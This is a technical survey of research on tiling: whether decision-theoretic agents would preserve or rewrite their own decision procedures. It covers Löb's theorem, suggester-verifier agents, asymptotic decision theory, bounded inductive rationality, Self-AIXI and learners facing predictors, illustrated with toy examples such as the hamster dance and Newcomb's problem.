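Computing the step may also take time or energy. If this lowers the agent's payoff by c more than becoming the rival would, copying is worth 0.95 − c, and the agent still has an incentive of size c to rewrite itself. With c = 0.1, for example, it gets 0.85 by copying and 0.95 by rewriting itself. The incentive never exceeds 0.36, because if c were larger, the agent would do better to guess left than to copy. If the rival has to do the same calculation on the same computer, the agent saves nothing by becoming it, so c is zero.

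Appel's proof fails at its last line, which replaces "the agent makes the move b" with "the rival makes whatever move it makes". This substitution requires the agent to have computed that the rival's move is b. In the hamster dance, the best move the agent can name is worth 0.59, while the rival's unnamed move is worth 0.95. The other three assumptions can all hold.

### Hidden moves, hidden reasons and hidden value

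An agent can sometimes copy a policy it doesn't understand. Suppose the commuter's neighbour pins a note reading "bicycle" or "train" to his door every morning. She doesn't know how he decides. He may study the forecast, or his knee may ache before a storm. She can still copy him by reading the note, and if she knows he has been right on 95% of mornings, she can weigh it accordingly.

She may also know what he will do without knowing how well it will turn out. Suppose he starts cycling in all weathers, and it is too early to tell whether this will make him faster or ill. Her uncertainty is no reason to give him her key and pass instead of copying him, because both would lead to the same rides. If anything, it is a reason to copy him, because she can stop if she notices that he is getting ill.

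If he kept the note in his pocket until after her train had left, she could not copy him. Knowing that he goes by his knee would not help her copy him, because she can't feel it. Knowing that he is right 95% of the time would not help her do so either, but it would give her a reason to let him decide. The incentive to self-modify is therefore strongest when an agent knows how good a policy is but not what it will do next.

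The note only has to be on the door by the time she leaves. Likewise, an agent that is certain to compute the rival's step in time already expects 0.95 from staying a maximiser. If there is a 20% chance that the computation won't finish, it expects

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.878,

and it would gain 0.072 by handing over the choice.

An agent that can't compute a rival's move loses something only if that move reflects information or calculation the agent lacks. If the rival chooses by tossing a coin, for example, the agent can do equally well in a fair environment by tossing a coin of its own.

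### A logical inductor and its computable rivals

The same limitation affects an earlier theorem by Sam Eisenstat, for which Appel wrote an exposition. Eisenstat's agent chooses between two actions on every turn. It uses a logical inductor's expectations to estimate the utility of taking each action now and making its own choices afterwards, then takes the action with the higher estimate. The theorem compares this agent with any rival whose moves an efficient program can compute. In the limit, the agent values making its own choices at least as highly as letting the rival choose for the next k turns and then choosing for itself again. The number k has to stay constant because the agent's trust in itself becomes reliable too slowly for k to keep growing.

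The main assumption is a stronger version of the equality between abstract and concrete expected utility. The two values must agree in the limit even when the agent supposes that its last few actions differed from the ones it took.

For a single turn, the proof is much like the one in Appel's later post. The agent can calculate the rival's action and could choose it, so its own choice is worth at least as much.

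When there are two turns, the agent supposes that the rival has made the first move and considers what the agent itself will think on the next turn. The single-turn argument applies on that turn, and because the inductor trusts its own future expectations, the conclusion also holds in the present. But to compare its options on the next turn, the agent must describe the supposed history as a list of particular actions, such as "left, then right", rather than as "whatever the rival did".

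This step fails if the rival's moves depend on the inductor's future prices. For example, a rival might go left exactly when the inductor's price for some statement is above 50 cents on the day of the move. The agent can fully understand this rule and still be unable to list the moves, because it has not yet calculated the prices.

The theorem therefore does not cover slightly modified versions of the agent itself, whose choices would depend on future prices as its own do. It is also hard to apply to any program that responds to its surroundings, because predicting the program requires simulating the surroundings too. Appel considered this a severe restriction. An agent that trusts only what it can simulate in advance avoids almost everything that makes tiling hard. Eisenstat's agent also plugs actions into a fixed function, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

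Appel's later proof relaxes the requirement so that it applies only one turn ahead. A rival whose move on Tuesday depends on Monday's prices is opaque to the agent on Sunday but transparent on Tuesday, when the agent has to act. Some rivals remain opaque even then. If a program always takes whichever of two boxes the maximiser leaves, its move can't be computed until the maximiser has chosen a box.

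Demski and colleagues exclude opaque policies by assumption. In the theorem where the agent reasons about its own decision procedure, every self-modification forces one particular action. In the hamster dance, such an agent could consider forcing itself to go left, which yields 0.59, or right, which yields 0.41, but not forcing itself to do whatever the rival does, which yields 0.95. Adding this option would break the proof at the step that replaces the forced action with the best action the agent can name.

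### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

An agent that can't predict a successor's moves might still be able to prove that all of them will be good. Much of the early work on tiling took this approach, using agents that act only if they can prove the action meets some standard. The approach runs into difficulty when the successor works the same way.

Suppose the agent proves statements in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and its successor will also act only on proofs in T. The natural argument for trusting the successor is that it will have a proof that its action is good, so the action will be good. This assumes that T is *sound*, meaning everything it proves is true. To make the argument within T, the agent must therefore prove "if T proves A, then A" for every statement A of the form "this action is good".

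Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any useful theory. As *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) formulates it, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. A theory can therefore vouch for its own proofs of A only if it already proves A. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". One then reasons inside T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it can derive A. So if T proves L, then T proves A.
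2. By assumption, if T proves A, then A. So if T proves L, then A.
3. This is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
4. T can therefore prove that it proves L, and together with step 2 this gives A.

If A is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If A is "this action is at least as good as doing nothing", an agent that could prove that whatever its successor proves is true could also prove A about every action, including disastrous ones. An agent that uses an ordinary, consistent theory avoids this but can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, however harmless the change.

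Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, whose abstract appeared in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. How an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself remained open.

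The obstacle also arises outside mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from common assumptions about knowledge and belief, including that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

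One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the assumption that the one before it is sound. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. However, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀.

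They see more promise in an infinite series of theories in which each one trusts the next, so that the agent never runs out of theories. But each theory trusts the next only about statements that some condition holds at every time, and the condition must be one that can be checked by calculation for any given time. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time t", asserted for every t, would qualify if the environment were computable.

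### Successors that cannot lose sooner

Vladimir Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the difficulty to a toy model. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X can read Y's source code. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor that *they* accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can consult a hypothetical oracle that determines whether Peano arithmetic can prove a given statement.

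X could win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but it could then never be improved. If it instead accepted every Y that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner, it would reject even itself, because of the Löbian obstacle.

X could try accepting Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". It would then accept itself, but by Löb's theorem it would also accept every other program. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner too. A proof that X accepts Y would therefore yield a proof of "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", which would make X accept Y. Peano arithmetic thus proves "if there is a proof that X accepts Y, then X accepts Y". By Löb's theorem, it also proves that X accepts Y, even if Y refuses chocolate.

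Slepnev's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X always accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Its successors then can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and the same argument applies to every larger number of steps. X also accepts itself, because it obviously can't lose in fewer steps than itself. The argument that made the previous rule accept everything doesn't work here, because if X accepts Y and can't lose in ten steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in nine.

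X doesn't have to predict any of Y's answers or prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. We rely on soundness only when we argue, from outside, that X is a winner. But the model has no uncertainty, and a single refusal makes a program a loser. The rival in the hamster dance takes a wrong step 5% of the time, so it would fail any test that required every step to be correct.

### Suggestions from an untrusted source

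An agent can also use a more capable program without letting it act. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an agent that delegates its actions to another program must vouch in advance for every judgement that program might make. The problem becomes much easier if the agent uses the program only to prove theorems and takes all actions itself.

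The *suggester-verifier* agent that Fallenstein and Soares study works in a similar way. It has a *fallback policy*, such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, an intelligent component that it does not fully trust. After each observation, the suggester may propose an action with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

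The suggester has to name its move, but it doesn't have to explain how it found the move. Suppose the agent earns a reward for finding two factors of a very large number. The suggester might find them by a method the agent could never follow, but the agent can check the answer by multiplying them.

This standard is stricter than the one a copying maximiser applies. Suppose the agent's fallback in the hamster dance is to step left, but the suggester remembers the dance and proposes stepping right. Under the agent's own model, left has a value of 0.59 and right has a value of 0.41. No valid proof can show that right is at least as good by that model, so the agent steps left, however often the suggester has been correct. A maximiser that took the suggester's record into account would step right. The agent is guaranteed only to do at least as well as its fallback policy by its own estimates,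 and it may miss much better actions that the suggester didn't propose.

The Löbian obstacle returns if the proposed action is to install a new suggester-verifier agent. The old agent must then prove that the new agent's fallback policy is at least as good as its own, and that the new agent will do at least as well as its fallback policy. The new agent will depart from its fallback policy only if it proves that doing so is at least as good, so to prove the second claim, the old agent must trust that what the new agent proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents the old agent from having that trust if both use the same theory.

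The Löbian obstacle also has an advantage, because it prevents the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, adds the possibility that the installation fails. The agent must then compare its fallback with an average over success and failure, in which a successful installation counts only for what the successor's *fallback policy* would earn. Suppose the installation has a 90% chance of success, the successor's fallback policy is worth 0.7, and a failed installation is worth 0.2. The average is

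0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The agent can approve the change if the old fallback is worth 0.6 and the agent trusts the successor's theory. If the old fallback is worth 0.66, this argument no longer justifies the change, even if the successor's suggester would very probably find something better. The successor's design can differ from the agent's, as long as the agent can prove that the successor departs from its fallback policy only when it has the required kind of proof.

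### Improvements that a check must miss

Requiring proof inevitably excludes some real improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is true of any automatic check that always finishes and never accepts a change for the worse. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0, and the check must decide whether a proposed replacement does better. One can construct a replacement that runs the check on its own code, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check therefore either accepts a replacement that still scores 0 or rejects one that scores 1.

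Using a randomized check that can be wrong up to a third of the time does not help. If such a check existed, an ordinary program could calculate how often it accepts across all possible coin tosses and so decide every case correctly, which no program can do. Asking only for *some* improvement from a list of proposals does not help either, because the program that generates the list can include a replacement of the same type.

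Copying does handle this particular replacement. An agent can reject it, run it, see that it outputs 1, and output 1 itself. This works because the replacement's output depends on the check's verdict, which the agent knows before it acts. If the output depended on the agent's own final output instead, the agent would have to act before it could find out what to copy.

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees for a limited test. If the check runs each of a finite number of replacements for a fixed time, it can find an improvement whenever one exists, but only as measured by performance within that time. They construct a series of changes that each raise this limited score and lower the true one.

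### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents tile. These agents don't have to prove that everything their successors conclude will be true. Under Appel's assumption of future-trust, for instance, an agent only has to expect its successor's estimates to be right on average.

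Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough without such suspicious-looking solutions, and that maximising expected utility is a better account of how agents behave. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that each of its actions meets some standard. The next steps would be to show that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions and to check what happens if the assumptions are not exactly true. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to be important for cooperation between agents.

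According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system by Christiano and others that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle still suffers from the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

Reasoning with probabilities can also make an agent more willing to adopt an opaque policy. An agent that required proof that every step of the hamster dance would be correct could not approve the rival, so it would stay as it was and forgo the 0.36. A maximiser accepts the rival's 95% success rate and rewrites itself. It remains a maximiser after the change if the rival is another maximiser with a better memory of the dance, but not if the rival is a fixed routine.

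## Learning agents that copy other policies

An agent can also choose all its actions by copying. On each turn it picks one of several policies and makes the move that policy would make. Suppose several of the commuter's neighbours travel her way. She could record how well each of them does and, each morning, do what the most promising one would do. If she were good at deciding whom to follow, she would gain nothing by handing one of them her key and pass. The designs below differ in what the agent has to know about the policies it copies, and nearly all their guarantees concern the long run.

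### Choosing a model and then a policy

*Asymptotic decision theory* (ADT) is a design for agents that use a logical inductor. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent starts with a finite list of policies it could copy, such as "always take one box", and a finite list of *models* of the environment, which Appel calls embedders. Each policy is a program that reads the inductor's current prices and outputs an action. The policies must be transparent because the agent has to run them, but their actions may depend on prices that did not exist the day before. Each model assigns a payoff, possibly a random one, to every action. The agent also has a series of error tolerances that shrinks towards zero, and it learns each turn's true payoff at least approximately by the next turn.

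The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. It tests every model against reality. It compares the payoff that the model assigns to the agent's own action with the payoff that the agent really expects. If they differ by more than the current tolerance, it discards the model for this turn.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates what it would earn there by copying the policy that looks best in that model. It selects the model with the highest estimate.
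3. It copies the policy that looks best in the selected model.

The second step is optimistic because the agent acts on the most favourable model it has not ruled out. If the agent then does worse than the model predicted, the model is less likely to pass the test next time.

Appel's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can out-think its predictor and work out her prediction before it chooses. The predictor pays $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability she assigns to the agent taking one box, and the agent gets another $1,000 if it takes both. Earlier agents based on logical inductors fail here because they rely on *exploration steps*, in which they occasionally act at random to learn what their options lead to. The predictor cannot foresee these steps, so her payment does not respond to them, and the agents learn that taking both boxes always adds $1,000. They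 take both more and more often until they earn only $1,000 per turn.

Suppose an ADT agent that has so far taken both boxes has three models, which assign these payoffs to the policies it could copy:

| Model | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The closed box is always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The payment follows the predictor's forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The closed box is always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

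The first two models correctly predict the $1,000 the agent has been earning, and the third does not. Of those two, the second predicts the higher payoff from copying, so the agent copies "always take one box". The inductor learns that the agent now takes one box, the predictor's forecast changes, and the agent gets the million.

The third model now becomes attractive to the agent, because it correctly predicts the million and also predicts another $1,000 for taking both boxes. But if the agent takes both with probability p, the model overestimates the agent's earnings by p × $1,000,000. The model can pass the test only if that error is within the tolerance, so as the tolerance shrinks to zero, the probability with which the agent can act on the model does too.

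ADT does not pay in the counterfactual mugging. In the discussion of Appel's post, one of ADT's inventors suggested that it could use a small amount of computing power to choose a policy and a large amount to run it. The inventor was not fully satisfied with this, because there is no standard way to decide how small the first amount should be.

### The limits of optimism

ADT works only with a finite list of models. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock. An infinite list could include, for every number n, a model in which the button gives n shocks and then a reward on every later press. However many shocks the agent has had, the list contains a model that fits them all and in which the next press begins the rewards, so the agent keeps pressing. One reader suggested penalising complicated models. ADT also optimises each choice separately, so it does not naturally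 handle problems that require a sequence of choices, such as cycling to the river and then crossing it.

The original paper on ADT contained a theorem that an agent that copies whichever policy looks best in a model does at least as well in the long run, in that model, as any policy on the list. Appel found that the theorem was false, and ADT's inventor accepted the correction. The Evil problem is a counterexample for Appel's version of the theory, and a more ordinary game is a counterexample for the original version, in which the agent may choose a probability for each policy. Suppose the agent gets 1 if it makes the same move as its opponent, and the opponent always uses the same probabilities as the agent but draws her move separately. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1. Because they tie, the agent mixes them equally, so it matches its opponent only half the time and earns 0.5.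 The proof relied on the false assumption that an agent mixing two equally good policies behaves like one of them.

Appel proposed a weaker conjecture, limited to regret-free environments, but suspected that it was false too. The reason was a game of chicken between an ADT agent and itself. A player gets 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 for a crash. The agent has two models. In one, the opponent follows whatever policy the agent copies, and the best policy on the list is to swerve at random 90% of the time, which earns

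0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81.

In the other model, the opponent is still the ADT agent, and going straight looks attractive if the opponent usually swerves. Both models pass the test because they make the same predictions about the agent's actual play. Appel found a stable pattern in which the agent uses the first model on 90% of turns and the second on 10%. Each model predicts a payoff of 0.81. But whenever the agent uses the second, so does its opponent, and they crash. The agent therefore earns 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729. This does not settle the conjecture, because Appel could not show that the second model was regret-free.

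### Hypotheses that keep their promises

An ADT agent needs models of the reward it would have received for actions it did not take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes that these rewards are difficult to learn because nobody observes the results of untaken actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid this difficulty in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by defining a reward only for the option the agent takes.

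The agent faces a series of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. For each problem, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within a time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it satisfies two conditions.

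The *no overestimation* condition requires that, in the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward. The *coverage* condition limits when the agent may reject a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate. The agent tests such a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends on some turns. The hypothesis's record is the total reward from these tests minus the total it promised for them. The agent may reject the hypothesis infinitely often only if this record falls without limit.

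An agent could satisfy the first condition by always estimating 0 and choosing badly. But a hypothesis that promised 0.3 and always delivered it would then promise more than the agent's estimate on every turn, and its record would never become bad. To satisfy the second condition, the agent has to raise its estimates to at least 0.3. It must then earn at least 0.3 on average to avoid overestimating.

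The conditions also give sensible results when the environment refers to the agent. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the first option pays 0.5, while the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it chooses the second. No agent can always know what both options would pay and take the better one, because whichever option it takes, the other is worth more. The inductive agent needs only the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5", which is correct whenever the agent follows it. The agent must eventually earn at least 0.5 on average, and since the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent has to take the first on almost every turn.

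The main guarantee generalises this example. Suppose that on each turn t, an efficient program can compute a number L_t and identify an option that pays at least L_t whenever the agent takes it. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. If one box always pays $1,000,000 when the agent takes it alone, the agent learns to earn that much on average. A similar theorem covers payoffs that efficient programs cannot distinguish from random ones. If an option pays 1 or 0 according to a distant binary digit of π, the agent learns to prefer it to a guaranteed 0.4 but not to a guaranteed 0.6.

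Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent, which holds an auction among its hypotheses on every turn. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer outbid the others. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, whose sum grows without limit over time, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The total allowance per turn shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating rewards in the long run.

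In the hamster dance, a hypothesis that gets 95% of the steps right could promise 0.94 and gain 0.01 on average each time it won the auction. The agent needs only the recommendation, the promise and the record, so the hypothesis's reasoning can stay hidden. But the agent must get the recommendation before it acts. A policy that takes too long to run is not among its hypotheses, and the theorems do not show that the agent could do as well as such a policy.

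The agent itself is also missing from the list. Under mild conditions, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time bound must itself take slightly longer than that bound, so it cannot treat its own future behaviour as one more policy to copy.

The criterion is also *myopic*, meaning that the agent learns to maximise its reward on the present turn and ignores the effects on later ones. Self-modification matters mainly because of its later effects, so the criterion alone does not establish tiling, though *Tiling Without Omniscience* builds a tiling argument on it. The criterion also does not determine how two such agents will treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate almost always, or to follow something very close to any other pattern in which both earn more on average than from mutual defection.

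### Improving on predicted behaviour

AIXI is an idealised agent that considers the distant future but that no computer could run. It assigns a probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it observes, and plans by exhaustive search. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) define a variant, Self-AIXI, that replaces the search with predictions of its own behaviour. Like AIXI, it assigns probabilities to possible environments, but it also assigns probabilities to the policies it might be following.

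Suppose the commuter treats her own habits in this way. She gives equal weight to two policies, one that cycles with probability 0.9 and one that cycles with probability 0.3, so she predicts that she will cycle with probability 0.6. If she then does cycle, the weight of the first policy rises to 0.75, and her prediction for the next similar morning rises to

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Self-AIXI estimates the value of taking each possible action now and then behaving as the mixture predicts, and it takes the action with the highest value. It maximises only over the current action and does not search for the best plan to follow it.

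A single step of this kind is never worse than following the predicted policy. If the commuter would cycle with probability 0.6, and cycling is worth 10 and the train 7, following her habits is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8.

Cycling for certain is worth 10. In general, a policy's value is an average of the values of its possible actions, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

The same reasoning applies to every later move. If an agent maximises for n moves and then follows the policy, maximising on the next move as well cannot make it worse off. Because Self-AIXI discounts later rewards, moves in the distant future make almost no difference, so maximising on every move is at least as good as following the policy throughout.

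The argument requires the policy's true values, and the policy must not act on information those values leave out. The rival in the hamster dance does act on such information. If the agent weights its own values for left and right by the probability that the rival takes each step, the average is 0.518. The agent gets 0.59 by maximising, which is more than this average but less than the 0.95 it would get by letting the rival choose. This gap does not arise in Self-AIXI, because every policy in the mixture responds only to the history the agent has seen, and the idealised agent can take full account of what each policy would do.

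Self-AIXI therefore needs to know how valuable each of its own moves would be if it followed the predicted policy afterwards, whereas a copying agent has to identify the best policy and find out that policy's next move.

### Convergence to full planning

As Self-AIXI acts, its history comes to include choices that improve on its earlier predictions. The mixture learns to predict these choices, so the agent's value estimates reflect the improvements, and the next maximising step improves on them further. Catt and colleagues prove that if the mixture contains the agent's actual policy, the expected difference between the value of the agent's predicted behaviour and the value of its best action converges to zero. This resembles Appel's assumption that abstract and concrete expected utility are equal, but here the equality follows from accurate self-prediction and holds only in the limit.

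It remains to show that a policy is close to optimal if no single step can improve it by much. Suppose the best single step gains at most β, and later values are discounted by a factor γ. The agent's shortfall from optimal behaviour is then at most β plus γ times its shortfall afterwards. If the shortfall is about the same everywhere, it is at most β/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

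However, the best action might lead to situations that the agent rarely enters and handles badly. The proof therefore assumes that the average shortfall after the best action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's usual actions. The limit becomes

β/(1 − γ(1 + α)).

If α is 0.05, the limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. If α is above 0.11, the formula gives no limit. Catt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that Self-AIXI satisfies this assumption for some small enough α, except perhaps with exotic classes of environments.

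Under these assumptions, the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. This result is weaker than convergence to the best policy for the true environment, which AIXI does not always achieve either. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

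### Agents inside their own hypotheses

The assumption that Self-AIXI's mixture contains its own policy is hard to satisfy. Catt and colleagues suggest that one could add the policy with some weight. But the agent uses the mixture to choose its actions, so adding a policy may change those choices, and the agent may no longer follow the policy that was added. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for two agents that try to predict each other. When one agent adds the other's policy to its mixture, its own policy can change, which makes the other's mixture out of date.

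Meulemans and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues left this problem unsolved, and they offer two solutions. One uses a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that consult it. The other is a new type of predictor that can reason about programs that use the same predictor. They also report that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) independently solves the problem for Self-AIXI with reflective oracles. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, but there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. According to that paper, assuming that different players use the same oracle is hard to justify, but an agent can sensibly use one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

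Meulemans and colleagues also change what the agent learns from its own actions. Self-AIXI updates its mixture of policies when it acts and its mixture of environments when it observes something. Their embedded agent instead has a single mixture of *universes*, each describing the agent and its surroundings together. The agent's own actions can therefore give it evidence about its surroundings, including other agents that may resemble it.

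The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose the agent gives probability s to its opponent being an exact copy, and otherwise expects her to cooperate with probability 0.5, whatever it does itself. If learning its own action does not change s, its options have these values:

- cooperate: 2s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + s
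- defect: 1 × s + 2 × (1 − s) = 2 − s

An embedded agent cooperates if s is above 0.5. Self-AIXI's beliefs about its opponent do not depend on its own choice, so it always expects to gain 1 by defecting.

The simplest embedded agent uses one maximising step, like Self-AIXI. A more elaborate version plans k moves ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. Once it has learned to predict its own k-step planning, planning k moves on top of that prediction amounts to planning 2k moves ahead, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, this version also converges to unlimited planning.

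### Learners that face predictors

Practical learning systems also improve their behaviour by choosing the actions with the highest learned values, but these values can mislead them if others respond to their policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest. If other drivers don't know which days are which, the car may learn that careful driving is better. Once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety benefits.

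Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. In their environments, payoffs can depend on the learner's action probabilities as well as on the action it takes. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, provided that it keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected value when the agent follows that policy.

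In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the probability p that the agent takes only that box. The closed box is worth 10 when full, and the open box is worth 5. The actions then have these expected values:

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5

For any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. Always taking one box would earn 10, but this type of learner cannot settle on it.

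Improving a policy by maximising also fails in this case. If an agent that always takes one box took both boxes once, and the predictor did not foresee it, the agent would earn 15. But if the agent makes taking both boxes its policy, the predictor leaves the closed box empty and the agent earns 5. The argument for maximising on every move assumed that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not directly to its policy.

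The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues learn to take one box, but with a different predictor from Bell and colleagues'. The guarantee for these agents requires taking one box to pay well every time, even when the agent is only testing a hypothesis. Bell and colleagues' predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of each random choice, so an agent that usually takes both boxes will usually find the box empty when it tries taking just one. If this predictor could foresee every choice, taking one box would always pay 10 and taking both would always pay 5, and an ordinary learner could learn to take one.

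Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs change continuously with the agent's probabilities, but a learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find it. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with probability 0.5. But a common type of learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimate and only occasionally tries the other, so it never chooses them equally often and cannot converge.

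More gradual learners can also fail. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to take each action equally often. When the learner is close to that policy, learning tends to push it away. They prove that learners of a broad type, including some that raise an action's probability smoothly as its estimated value rises, almost surely never settle on any policy in this problem.

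These results depend partly on how long the learner keeps experimenting. If it eventually stops trying some actions, its estimates of their value can remain wrong. Bell and colleagues then prove only that the actions it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, so a learner that stopped testing two-boxing early enough could settle on taking one box and keep earning 10.

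## Errors, exploration and long chains of trust

Most of the guarantees for learning agents concern the long run. On any given turn, an agent's estimates are only approximately right, but the proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* uses exact equalities. Appel considers this one of the proof's main weaknesses, because a logical inductor satisfies the equalities only in the limit.

The argument remains useful when errors are small. The proof replaces one estimate with another five times, three times at turn 2 and twice when it carries both sides of the comparison back to turn 1. If each replacement can be wrong by up to 0.01, the agent may value becoming the rival up to 0.05 more than staying a maximiser, so any motive to rewrite itself would be weak.

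An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate needs only a weak motive to modify itself. Appel's tie-breaking rule does not help, because errors in the estimates keep equally valuable options from tying exactly. One could make the agent stay as it is unless switching looks better by more than 0.05, but it would then reject some real improvements, and it would need to know how large its errors can be. The theory of logical inductors provides no such bound for a particular turn.

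### Why the agent needs random actions and the proof forbids them

The maximiser's estimates are conditional on its actions, so calculating one involves dividing by the probability of the action. If the maximiser hardly ever takes that action, the division can greatly magnify an error. If it is certain that it won't take the action, the estimate is undefined.

Such errors can also perpetuate themselves. An agent that always turns right might come to believe that it would turn left only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning left to go badly, so it never turns left and never discovers its mistake. Appel warns that self-fulfilling prophecies like this can arise if the agent has no exploration steps.

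The agent can explore less and less often, but it must never stop exploring. The useful theorems about logical inductors apply to an action only if the sum of its probabilities over all turns is infinite. If the agent explores with probability 1/n on turn n, the expected number of explorations is about 7.5 after 1,000 turns and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. If the probability is 1/n², the expected number never exceeds 1.65, so the agent will almost certainly stop exploring eventually.

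However, the tiling proof relies on the maximiser picking the best option it has, which an exploring agent does not always do. Say the commuter values cycling at 10 and the train at 7, but on 10% of mornings she decides by tossing a coin. She then takes the train on 5% of mornings, and making her own choice is worth

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85.

A neighbour who always cycles would get her 10. She could copy him every morning, but she knows that she won't, so she gains 0.15 by giving him her key and pass. She would gain just as much by becoming a version of herself that never tosses the coin. An exploring maximiser can therefore have a motive to remove its own exploration, and its estimates for the options it no longer tries may then become unreliable.

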